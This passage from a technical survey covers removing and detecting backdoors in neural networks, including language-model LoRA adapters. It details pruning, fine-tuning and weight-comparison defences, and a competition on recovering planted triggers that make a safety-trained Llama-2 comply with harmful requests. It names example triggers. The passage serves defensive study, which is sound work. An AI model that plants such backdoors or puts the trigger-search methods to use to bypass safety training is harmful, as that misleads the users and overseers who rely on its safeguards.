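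Fine-tuning can also undo the pruning. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, pruned a traffic-sign classifier until its attack success rate (ASR) was 0.3%. Fine-tuning it on clean data brought the ASR back up to 99%. They chose which neurons to prune by a different rule from Fine-Pruning's, but they also pruned first and then fine-tuned.

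### Pruning sensitive neurons

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) look for neurons that cause mistakes when their weights change slightly. Suppose that, on a clean image, a neuron's weighted inputs add up to −1.0 and its bias is 0.8. The total is −0.2, so a ReLU outputs zero. Shrinking the weights by 40% and increasing the bias by 40% raises the total to −0.6 + 1.12 = 0.52, so the neuron becomes active without any trigger.

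Wu and Wang made changes like this to all the neurons at once, choosing the changes to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. The backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one and mostly predicted the attacker's target class when they were wrong, apparently because the changes had activated the backdoor.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solves

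minimise over m: α·L(m·w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ and ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, L is the cross-entropy on clean data, and δ and ξ are the relative changes to each neuron's weights and bias, all between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second lowers the masks of neurons where a small change could do a lot of damage. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4.

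Each round of the algorithm starts with random changes, adjusts them in one step to increase the loss, and then adjusts the masks to reduce the whole expression. After 2,000 rounds, it removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2, without fine-tuning. An 18-layer ResNet has 4,810 masks to learn, compared with 11 million weights, so the method can work with few images.

Wu and Wang compared repairs on small photographs (CIFAR-10), using 500 clean images. The table gives averages over six attacks.

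| Repair | ASR | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 12.4% | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 3.0% | 7.0 |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 |
| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 |

ANP did best on both measures, but its results can depend heavily on ε and on how thoroughly it searches for harmful changes. For a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern over the whole image, one search step per round with ε at 0.4 reduced the ASR to 0.5%, while ten steps left it at 31%. When changes this large are allowed, a thorough search also finds many harmless neurons that look sensitive. With ε at 0.1, ten steps worked better, reducing the ASR to 0.9%, while one step left it at 65%.

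A defender can't see these differences on a suspect network. Wu and Wang suggest tuning ANP on a known attack. This is easier for a defender who has a clean network with the same architecture, because she can plant a backdoor in a copy of it, find settings that remove that backdoor, and use them on the suspect network. The architecture can affect which settings work. For example, ANP didn't converge on MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, until Wu and Wang halved ε.

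### Fine-tuning and distillation

*Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) describes a way to make fine-tuning more effective. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean data and uses it as the teacher. She then fine-tunes the original network, the student, to give the correct labels and match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows where in an image a convolutional layer responds most strongly, and is unrelated to attention between tokens in a language model. It can be computed by adding up the squared activations of all the channels at each position. If two channels have activations of 3 and 1 at one position and 0 and 1 at another, the map has values of 10 and 1. Labels correct only the network's final output, while the maps also correct its intermediate layers. According to *Neural Attention Distillation*, correcting the intermediate layers removes the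 network's attention to the trigger far more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning or pruning.

The teacher began as a copy of the backdoored network, so if fine-tuning leaves part of the backdoor in it, the student may keep that part too. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, report that the method leaves a significant attack success rate (ASR) and lowers accuracy. Their version also matches the relationships between different kinds of attention map. They report that it reduced the ASR by up to 94.85% compared with the original method, though this is the best case from tests on six attacks.

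FT-SAM instead changes how fine-tuning calculates its updates. A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so its loss is low and ordinary fine-tuning hardly moves the weights. FT-SAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which finds a small change to the weights that increases the loss, then calculates the update from the gradient at the changed weights. For example, if the loss is w² and w is 0.01, the gradient is 0.02. If we first increase w by 0.1, the gradient is 0.22, 11 times as large. The method favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, and it can disrupt a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning would leave intact. But it still uses only clean images, so its objective doesn't refer directly to the backdoor.

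### Unlearning a trigger

A defender who has recovered a trigger can paste it onto clean images, keep their correct labels and fine-tune the network on them, which teaches it to ignore the trigger. How well this works depends on how closely the recovered trigger matches the attacker's, and trigger inversion sometimes finds quite a different one.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for the trigger and unlearn it in the same procedure, called I-BAU. In outline, it solves

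minimise over θ: max over δ of the average of L(f(x + δ; θ), y)

θ stands for the network's weights, x and y are clean images and their correct labels, and δ is a single pattern of limited size added to all the images. The inner search finds the pattern that causes the most errors, and the outer one changes the weights so that it no longer does. The defender doesn't have to know the target or decide which class looks suspicious.

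Changing the weights changes which pattern is worst. A simple algorithm that alternates between the two searches would ignore this effect, because it treats the pattern as fixed whenever it updates the weights. I-BAU estimates the effect using an implicit hypergradient and includes it in the weight update.

Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with six other defences on eleven attacks and two datasets. It usually did much better than the best of them and otherwise about as well, and its results varied less with the type of trigger and the amount of clean data. I-BAU is limited because a single added pattern can't exactly reproduce a trigger that warps each image differently. SAU, a later method, also unlearns adversarial examples associated with the backdoor.

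Iwahana and colleagues simulate the trigger's effect on the features that feed the final layer. For each class, they calculate the smallest shift in these features that would make the network assign every clean image to that class. Suppose there are two classes, and the final layer's row of weights for class 1 minus its row for class 2 is (3, 4). If the clean image furthest from class 1 scores 10 points lower for class 1 than for class 2, the shift s must satisfy 3s₁ + 4s₂ ≥ 10. The shortest such shift is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2.

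A backdoor brings the target class closer to the other images, so its shift should be unusually short. If a class's shift is short enough to count as an outlier, the method fine-tunes the network with

minimise over θ: L(W·h + b, y) + β·L(W·(h + s) + b, y)

Here h is the list of features for a clean image, W and b are the final layer's weights and biases, and β sets the importance of the second term. The network has to give the correct label both with and without the shift. The method assumes a single target class, and Iwahana and colleagues leave backdoors with several targets to future work.

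### Moving away from the original weights

Fine-tuning tends to keep a network close to the weights the attacker supplied. D3, a 2025 method, addresses this by moving the network away from those weights. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, describe it as a constrained optimisation problem that increases the distance ‖w − w₀‖ between the new weights w and the original weights w₀ while keeping the network accurate on clean data. The idea is that many sets of weights do the ordinary task well, and those far from w₀ are less likely to contain the backdoor.

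In one of Song and colleagues' tests, on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), D3 reduced the attack success rate to 0.05%. Overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points, although it fell sharply for some classes. FST, an earlier fine-tuning method, applies a similar idea to the final layer by pushing its weights away from their original values.

Moving the weights away from their original values doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. In the small network that illustrated scale symmetry, changing the weights from (2, −1, 5, 3) to (4, −1, 2.5, 3) moves them a distance of 3.2 without changing any output. A backdoored network could move the same way and keep its backdoor. D3's success suggests that its updates usually do more than rescale the weights, but a defender can't use the distance to check whether a repair worked.

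### Selective Amnesia

Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, but it would also erase everything else the network had learned, so the defender would in effect be training a new network. Selective Amnesia (SEAM), developed by a TrojAI team from the company Peraton and Indiana University Bloomington, tries to erase the backdoor while making the ordinary task easy to relearn.

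SEAM is based on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to forget an old task when it trains on a new one. The defender first trains the network on clean images with random labels. A stop sign might get the label "warning" and a warning sign the label "speed limit". This damages both the network's accuracy on its ordinary task and the backdoor. The defender then trains the network on a small set of clean images with correct labels, which teaches it the ordinary task again but not the backdoor.

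Fine-tuning on random labels changes the weights much more per step than fine-tuning on correct ones. With cross-entropy loss, the update to the labelled class's score is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives that class. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.01. If it gives a random label a probability of 0.001, the factor is 0.999, about 100 times larger. Fine-tuning on correct labels would need many more steps to change the network as much.

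SEAM doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the target. In the reported experiments, it did better than earlier defences on both image and language tasks. But neurons that are inactive on every clean image receive no direct updates, whatever the labels, so SEAM has to disrupt them indirectly by changing the layers before and after them. The final accuracy also depends on how well the small set of correctly labelled examples represents the task, because the network uses that set to relearn what it lost in training on random labels.

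### Replacing the final layer

ETF-FT, from a TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, relies on a regularity called neural collapse. When a large network trains long enough, its features for images of the same class become nearly identical, and the classes spread out symmetrically. The final layer's rows of weights also come to have the same length and the same angle between every pair. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF.

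For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two rows is −1/(C − 1). With three classes, the rows could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96°. The team found that backdoors disrupted this symmetry across a range of datasets and architectures.

The defender replaces the final layer's weights with a randomly oriented simplex ETF, freezes them, and fine-tunes the other layers on a small clean dataset. The new rows have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, so the target class can't keep an unusually large row of the kind that Fields and colleagues' test checks for. The new rows also point in random directions, so the earlier layers must change their features to match, which changes the network more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

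The team reports that ETF-FT works on both transformers and convolutional networks, against various kinds of attack, and that the clean data don't have to come from the original training set. This would help someone who has downloaded a network without its data. ETF-FT is probably weaker against a backdoor in the earlier layers. If the trigger gives a stop sign almost the same features as a speed-limit sign, fine-tuning could move both signs' features to the new "speed limit" row.

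The same team's MergeGuard removes nonlinear steps between fully connected layers. Two layers with no nonlinear step between them are equivalent to one, because B(Ax) = (BA)x, so the defender can merge them and remove layers associated with the backdoor. MergeGuard made some transformers up to 15% smaller without reducing their accuracy.

### Nine repairs on three datasets

Iwahana and colleagues tested nine repair methods, including their own, on ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor. The defender had 5% of the training data. Three of the methods have not been described yet. CLP prunes channels whose weights could greatly amplify a change in their input. RNP makes the network unlearn its ordinary task and then recover, which shows which neurons to prune. TSBD resets the weights that change most during such unlearning and then fine-tunes the network.

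Each cell gives the average ASR and then the average clean accuracy, both as percentages. The averages for the first two datasets cover all six attacks. The TinyImageNet averages, for a dataset with 200 kinds of object, leave out Lira, an attack that learns an almost invisible trigger.

| Repair | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 94 | 99 / 94 | 100 / 62 |
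| Fine-Pruning | 20 / 93 | 65 / 95 | 40 / 58 |
| ANP | 49 / 90 | 59 / 84 | 77 / 36 |
| CLP | 29 / 76 | 52 / 81 | 2 / 51 |
| RNP | 63 / 94 | 14 / 88 | 13 / 54 |
| TSBD | 47 / 80 | 75 / 93 | 43 / 51 |
| FT-SAM | 2 / 93 | 34 / 95 | 0.3 / 54 |
| FST | 40 / 93 | 36 / 90 | 6 / 53 |
| SAU | 1 / 90 | 0.1 / 93 | 3 / 54 |
| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 2 / 92 | 2 / 94 | 0.5 / 59 |

Only SAU and the new method had a low average ASR on all three datasets. FT-SAM had a low average on every dataset except the traffic signs. The averages don't show how often a repair either removed a backdoor almost completely or barely affected it. The next table gives the ASR for two attacks that paste a picture of a sunflower onto the image. The Trojan attack uses a small sunflower with a transparent background.

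| Repair | Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Trojan | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| RNP | Trojan | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FT-SAM | BadNets | 3% | 100% | 0.2% |
| ANP | BadNets | 3% | 100% | 92% |
| CLP | BadNets | 33% | 93% | 0.3% |

Fine-Pruning worked against an attack on photographs but gave no protection from the same attack on traffic signs. Accuracy on the signs rose slightly, from 94.4% to 94.8%, so a defender who checked only accuracy would have missed the failure. CLP failed more visibly on a CIFAR-10 network with a warping trigger. Accuracy fell to 10% and the attack success rate stayed at 100%, as if the network gave the target class for every image.

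The results also depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy after ANP was 90% for a ResNet-18 but only 34% for a ResNet-50. With FT-SAM, the average attack success rate was 2% for the ResNet-18 and 6% for the ResNet-50, while with the new method it was about 2% for both.

ANP did far worse in Iwahana and colleagues' tests than in Wu and Wang's own, even though the defender had five times as many CIFAR-10 images. For the attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image, Wu and Wang report an ASR of 0.5% after repair, while Iwahana and colleagues report 91%. Wu and Wang used random noise as the faint picture, and Iwahana and colleagues used Hello Kitty. The two groups also trained their networks differently and used slightly different settings for ANP. It isn't clear which difference mattered most, but evidently a defender can't predict whether a repair will work from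 the attack's name alone.

The comparison probably favours the new method somewhat. Iwahana and colleagues set β to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for traffic signs and 0.1 for TinyImageNet after seeing how each value affected accuracy and ASR. They chose 2.0 because smaller values didn't remove some of the traffic-sign backdoors, which a real defender couldn't have known. They also replaced TSBD's special fine-tuning step with an ordinary one because the original greatly reduced accuracy. Several of the other methods also had settings chosen for each dataset, but FT-SAM and SAU ran with a public benchmark's configuration. This makes SAU's results more impressive, although it lost about 8 points of accuracy on TinyImageNet.

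### How much clean data a repair needs

Pruning generally needs the least data because it has few values to learn. ANP worked with 500 images in Wu and Wang's tests, and CLP needs none because it examines only the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights, so with a small dataset it can reduce accuracy even when it removes the backdoor. With the same 500 images, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate lowered accuracy by 7 points. The original experiments on attention distillation used 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

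Iwahana and colleagues tested their unlearning method with different amounts of clean data. With 1% of the training set, the average attack success rate was 1% or lower on all three datasets, but accuracy fell from 94% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 94% to 70% on traffic signs. With 5% of the training set, accuracy on traffic signs stayed at 94%.

Iwahana and colleagues attribute this drop to the complexity of the traffic-sign data. Another possible reason is that β was 20 times higher than for TinyImageNet, where reducing the data from 5% to 1% lowered accuracy only from 59% to 57%. If so, the defender would need more data for backdoors that are hard to remove, because those require a higher β.

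SEAM and ETF-FT are both supposed to work with little clean data, but the source of the data may matter as much as the amount. Song and colleagues cite research in which the success of repairs varied substantially with where the defender's clean data came from. ETF-FT's ability to use data from outside the training set would be an advantage if independent tests confirm it.

### Repairing a clean network

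Since detectors raise false alarms, defenders will sometimes repair networks that never had a backdoor. They might also skip detection and repair every network they download. Repairing a clean network removes no attack, so the main effect is usually a loss of accuracy. For clean networks, TrojAI's repair score, Fidelity, therefore counts only the accuracy kept.

Most repair methods don't include a test for whether the network has a backdoor. ANP would prune some neurons even in a clean network, because Wu and Wang's clean network also made errors when they changed its weights, though fewer than the backdoored ones. Fine-tuning methods would also change a clean network's weights. The comparison of nine repairs measured the accuracy lost on ordinary images, so it gives a rough idea of how much a clean network would lose. With FT-SAM, the loss might be about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 8 points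 on TinyImageNet.

Iwahana and colleagues' method can avoid this problem because it first looks for a class with an unusually short shift, measured in standard deviations from the average. The shortest shift was 1.5 standard deviations below the average in the clean CIFAR-10 network and at least 2.3 below in the backdoored ones, so a cut-off of 2 separated them. In the clean TinyImageNet network, the shortest shift was 2.5 below, and the researchers used a cut-off of 3.5. That cut-off could never flag a CIFAR-10 network, because with ten classes no value can be more than 3 standard deviations from the average.

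None of the three clean networks had a class beyond its cut-off, so the method would have left them all unchanged. One clean network per dataset is too few to estimate how often the method raises false alarms. A defender with several clean networks of the same architecture and task could measure how much their shortest shifts vary and set the cut-off from that.

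## Using a shared base model to find and undo the change

A defender who repairs a network by itself has to guess which of its weights produce the backdoor. If she also has the base model that the supplier started from, she can calculate exactly what the supplier changed:

Δ = w_suspect − w_base

Each w is the full list of a model's weights. If the base model is clean, any backdoor is in Δ. Discarding Δ would then certainly remove the backdoor, but it would also remove everything else the model learned from fine-tuning, which is presumably what the defender downloaded the model for.

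### What the difference contains

The difference mixes the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning because both come from the same training run. With plain gradient descent, the total change is

Δ = −η · Σₜ (cₜ + pₜ)

Here η is the learning rate, and cₜ and pₜ are the parts of the gradient at step t that come from clean and poisoned examples. The defender sees only the total change in each weight, and so can't tell whether a weight that rose by 0.006 gained 0.004 from the clean examples and 0.002 from the poisoned ones, or gained 0.007 from the clean ones and lost 0.001 to the poisoned ones. Even the attacker couldn't separate the two completely, because later clean gradients depend on weights that earlier poisoned examples changed.

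The backdoor can account for only a small part of the change from the base model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a language model to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to hijack an application built on a language model. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a 100% attack success rate, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 95%. A language model already has internal features that respond to particular words, so fine-tuning may only need to connect one of them to the attacker's answer.

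Many suppliers now publish only the difference between their model and the base model, for example as a LoRA adapter. The adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter's rank is 16, B and A contain 131,072 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in W. The defender can check that her copy of the base model is genuine by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the file, with the published one. Before comparing adapters, she needs to multiply B by A, because doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes both matrices but not their product.

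A detector trained on such differences may later have to classify an adapter that has an unfamiliar trigger or was made for another base model or architecture. A new base model can be a problem even when its matrices have the same sizes, because the same weight may have a quite different effect there.

### Classifiers for LoRA adapters

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for seven base models. Its detector, also called PEFTGuard, multiplies out the adapter's changes to two matrices in every attention layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, this gives 64 matrices with more than a billion numbers in total. A convolutional layer condenses them, and a small network then labels the adapter clean or backdoored.

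The detector was between 98% and 100% accurate when the test adapters had the same kind of backdoor as the training adapters. With only 100 training adapters and one base model, it was 97% accurate, and with 200 it made no mistakes. MNTD, the query-based detector, was 51% accurate on the same instruction-following task.

Sun and colleagues then trained the detector on one attack and tested it on others, keeping the base model and the news-classification task the same. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, a grammatical template and a biblical writing style. Each cell gives accuracy followed by AUC.

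| Attack in the test | Trained on fixed sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on grammar | Trained on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% / 1.00 | 50% / 0.67 | 61% / 0.85 | 50% / 0.72 |
| Rare word | 54% / 0.85 | 100% / 1.00 | 57% / 0.83 | 50% / 0.80 |
| Grammar | 54% / 0.89 | 50% / 0.72 | 99% / 1.00 | 50% / 0.85 |
| Style | 64% / 0.97 | 50% / 0.66 | 95% / 0.99 | 100% / 1.00 |

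Accuracy on an unfamiliar attack was usually close to chance, but the AUC was often much better. A detector trained on the fixed sentence ranked the style backdoors well (AUC 0.97) but misclassified more than a third of the adapters, so its threshold must have been wrong. A defender with several clean adapters for the same base model might be able to correct this by using those adapters' scores to set the threshold.

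Training on three attacks at once worked much better. Sun and colleagues used a loss that groups adapters by label, then averaged the weights of three classifiers. Accuracy on the fourth attack was between 90% and 95%. This is good evidence of transfer, but only to new triggers, because the base model was still Llama-2-7B and every attack on the news task targeted the category "World". The classifier may partly have learned to detect an unusual preference for that category in the weights.

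A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA. But on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, its AUC was 0.00, meaning it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A base model with matrices of a different size requires a new classifier.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, replaced the billion numbers with 20. They expected a backdoor to concentrate an adapter's change in a few directions, because it ties a simple trigger to a simple response. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they measured the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, how heavy-tailed the weights were, and two measures of concentration:

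E = σ₁ / Σⱼ σⱼ and H = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / Σₖ σₖ

The σ's are the singular values in descending order. A concentrated change has a high E and a low entropy H. For example, singular values of 6, 1 and 1 give an E of 0.75 and an H of 0.74, while 3, 3 and 2 give an E of 0.38 and an H of 1.08.

For each of three base models, the researchers trained a logistic regression on up to 500 adapters and tested it on 100 more, half of them backdoored. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly. But training and testing used the same two triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and each base model had its own detector. The result shows that the method works on new training runs, but it is little evidence that the method works on new triggers or new base models. Each detector was tested on only 50 clean adapters, so seeing no false alarms is consistent with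 a true rate of up to about 6%.

The most informative measurement also differed between base models. With each measurement averaged over the four matrices, heavy tails alone gave an AUC of 0.98 on Llama, but the best single measurement was concentration on Qwen and entropy on Gemma. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the measurements more than a backdoor did.

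Lelle tested transfer to other base models. One statistic measured how much the size of the change varied from one weight matrix to another. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. On the 7-billion-parameter version, which has a different base and architecture, its AUC was only 0.65, although the trigger was the same. The random seed now affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. The second test had only four clean adapters, and some of the 19 poisoned ones were trained on as few as three poisoned examples, so the exact AUC is uncertain.

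On a small Llama model, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, while the average size of the change separated the adapters perfectly. Even on the original Qwen model, the threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The adapter's configuration file lists its rank, so a defender can choose a matching threshold, but setting that threshold requires labelled adapters of the same rank.

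Results from running the model transferred better. Lelle put various phrases before prompts and measured how often each phrase changed the answer to "benign". Thresholds set on the small Qwen model also worked on the larger Qwen and on Llama, both of which had new bases and architectures. The method depends on choosing phrases that resemble the trigger. The original trigger was a citation of an internet standard, "RFC 8472", and any reference to an RFC activated the backdoor, while references to other standards mostly didn't. When the test phrases had nothing in common with the trigger, the detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.92. With a completely different trigger on the original base, one of the detector's two measurements failed entirely.

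### Comparing models from the same base

A defender may have several models fine-tuned from one base and no labels for any of them. A competition at SaTML, a 2024 conference on machine-learning security, was an unusually clear test of what she could learn by comparing them. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes how the organisers trained five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests and gave each a different backdoor. Adding the right string to any prompt made the model comply. Entrants knew that all five models had backdoors and had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each. A separate model scored how harmful the replies were.

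The vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, so even the shortest strings had 3 × 10²² possibilities. The winning team, TML, reduced the search by comparing the models' embeddings, the lists of 4,096 numbers that represent each token at the input. Tokens in a trigger appear unusually often during poisoned training, so their embeddings should move further than most. For a given token, let v₀ be its embedding in the base model and let models r and s change it by Δᵣ and Δₛ. Then

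vᵣ − vₛ = (v₀ + Δᵣ) − (v₀ + Δₛ) = Δᵣ − Δₛ

Subtracting one sibling model's embedding from the other's cancels the base model's embedding, so the team didn't need a copy of the base. It also cancels any change that safety training made equally in both models. Subtracting the base model from one suspect would have left that change in the difference, so a sibling can be a better comparison than the base.

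A large difference doesn't show which of the two models moved the token. TML therefore compared each model with all the others. Suppose model A's trigger contains "apple", B's contains "river" and C's contains "stone". Comparing A with B picks out "apple" and "river", and comparing A with C picks out "apple" and "stone". Only "apple" appears in both comparisons, so it probably belongs to A's trigger.

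The team listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest differences for each pair of models and kept those that appeared in all four of a model's comparisons. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. Sixty-two candidates can form about 900 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search that changes one token at a time and keeps any change that makes the replies more harmful.

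The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, averaged each token's distance from its counterparts in the other four models. For one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so he tried adding "Global" and "ing" and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The actual trigger was the same except for an exclamation mark at the end. He recovered another trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly.

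The two entries that compared models came first and second of the 12, with total scores of −33.4 and −29.7, where lower means more harmful. The third-place entry, which used a genetic algorithm on each model separately, scored −20.4, and the real triggers scored −37.7. TML won partly because it also used gradients to guide the search on models that refused requests in nearly the same words each time. On one model, the gradient-guided search produced a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

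The method worked on five different triggers, but all five models had the same base and architecture. It also helped that a quarter of the training data was poisoned, which moves the trigger's embeddings much further than a subtle attack would, and that fine-tuning changed the embeddings at all, since many LoRA adapters don't. Rando and colleagues warn that a defender is unlikely to have several models with the same original embeddings and different poisoned training data. But a defender may well have clean models fine-tuned from the same base, since developers publish many fine-tuned versions of popular models. Those should work at least as well for comparison, because they have no trigger tokens of their own.

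A defender who has no related models to compare with the suspect can make some. One method in TrojAI compares the suspect with students distilled from it, which are models trained to reproduce its outputs. If the defender distils them using only clean inputs, the students are trained on the suspect's ordinary behaviour but never on its response to the trigger. They should therefore resemble it on the ordinary task and differ from it when the trigger is present.

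Training several students also shows how much variation to expect by chance. If the students' scores for an input differ from one another by about 0.5, but the suspect's score differs from all of theirs by 3, the defender has reason to examine that input more closely. If the students start from the same base model as the suspect, the units of all the models are in the same order, so the defender can compare weights as well. A poorly distilled student will differ from the suspect for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and one that copies the suspect's output probabilities very closely may pick up traces of the backdoor.

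### Averaging models

If the suspect has a backdoor, a sibling without it can also help with repair. Averaging the two models' weights halves the backdoor's contribution and preserves what they have in common. If the suspect's weights are w₀ + s + b and the sibling's are w₀ + s, where w₀ is the base, s is the change for the shared task and b is the backdoor, their average is w₀ + s + b/2.

For example, a tiny model could classify film reviews using two weights. It multiplies a review's opinion score, from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), by the first weight and adds the second if the trigger word is present. If the total is positive, the model labels the review positive. Both weights are zero in the base model.

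| Model | Opinion weight | Trigger weight | Score for a very bad review | The same review with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 2 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Clean sibling | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | −4 | −1 |

The trigger makes the suspect model call a very bad review positive. After averaging, the trigger still raises the score, but not enough to change the answer, and the model judges ordinary reviews exactly as before. If the trigger weight had been 10, the averaged model would have given the bad review a score of 1, and the attack would still have worked. In that case, averaging the suspect with two clean siblings would have reduced the weight to 3.3 and the score to −0.7.

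Real networks don't behave this simply. If the backdoor depends on changes in two successive layers, halving both could reduce its effect to a quarter. Averaging also halves any skill that only the suspect has, so it is better suited to siblings fine-tuned for similar tasks. The models need a common base so that their units correspond. If the siblings have the same backdoor, perhaps because their developers used the same poisoned dataset, averaging preserves it along with the shared skills.

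Sun and colleagues tested a related repair called fine-mixing, which uses the original pretrained model in place of the sibling. It combines the suspect model's weights with those of the pretrained model, then fine-tunes the result on clean data. Mixing weakens both the backdoor and the model's performance on its task, and fine-tuning restores that performance. The suspect model was a Llama-2-7B film-review classifier with a fixed sentence as its trigger, and the defender had 2,500 clean reviews per class.

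| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 9.8% | 93.9% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2% | 96.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0% | 64.6% |

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer good answers to bad ones, ruined the classifier here. Fine-mixing did best overall, though its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was mainly in accuracy. Its attack success rate was not far above the 4.6% that Sun and colleagues give for an unattacked model, which still makes some mistakes. The experiment covered only one attack on one base model.

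Merging adapters doesn't always weaken a backdoor. Sun and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived when attackers combined backdoored adapters with clean ones, whereas merging full models often weakened them. This may be because people often add adapters together to combine their skills, instead of averaging them. Adding a translation adapter to the film-review model would leave the trigger weight at 6, so the attack would work as well as before.

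### Correcting activations

A defender can also leave the weights alone and correct the activations as the model runs. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a method that compares the suspect model with the trusted base model in each layer, estimates the direction in which they differ, and steers the suspect model back toward the base. It doesn't need the trigger, and in tests with five attacks and three base models, it reduced the effect of triggers while preserving ordinary performance. Preparing each correction took less than 20 seconds. The difference from the base model also includes what the adapter learned for its intended task, so steering too strongly would presumably undo some of that learning.

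If the defender knows the trigger, she can measure the backdoor's direction separately from the rest of the fine-tuning. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, did this for image classifiers. They ran each model on pairs of images that were identical except for the trigger, and calculated

r = average of (a′ − a)

where a is a layer's activations for the clean image and a′ its activations for the image with the trigger. If one pair gives (1, 2) and (4, 6), and another gives (3, 0) and (6, 4), both differences are (3, 4), and so is r. Differences between the images themselves cancel.

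They then removed this direction from the weights. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. Scaling r to length 1 and replacing each output matrix W with

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

prevents every layer from adding anything in direction r. With the example above, r becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a layer would have added (5, 0), its component along r is 3, so the edited layer adds (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along r.

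Across 33 models trained on three datasets, this lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models also gave the original label for 65% of images with the trigger, up from 2%. The one clear failure was with an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. Its backdoor survived on CIFAR-100, while the ASR for every other attack fell below 5%.

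This repair requires the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues present the method as a way to study backdoors, not as a practical defence. A defender could try to reconstruct the trigger, but an inexact reconstruction might give a different direction. The experiment still shows that the backdoor can be narrow enough to remove without disturbing much else.

The same trigger also tended to affect the same layers in different models. The classifier's summary token collects information from all parts of the image. For one attack with a faint, image-specific pattern, r began to control this token around the fifth or sixth of 12 layers on all three datasets, with either 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. Visible patch triggers generally reached the token in later layers. Two other transformer architectures showed a similar contrast between a patch and a warping trigger.

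These comparisons kept the type of trigger the same while changing the dataset, the poisoning rate or the architecture. They suggest that a defender who has studied one type of trigger will know roughly which layers to inspect in the next model. They don't show that she could reuse the correction, because the researchers calculated r separately for each model they edited.

If two models share a base, a defender can apply one model's correction to the other without conversion, because their activations have the same length and their positions still correspond. Whether the correction works depends on how similar the two backdoors' directions are. Suppose the first model's direction is (1, 0) and the second's is (0.8, 0.6). Removing the first direction from the second leaves (0, 0.6), so 60% of the backdoor's signal remains. If the triggers are unrelated, the directions could be perpendicular,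 in which case the correction would remove none of the signal.

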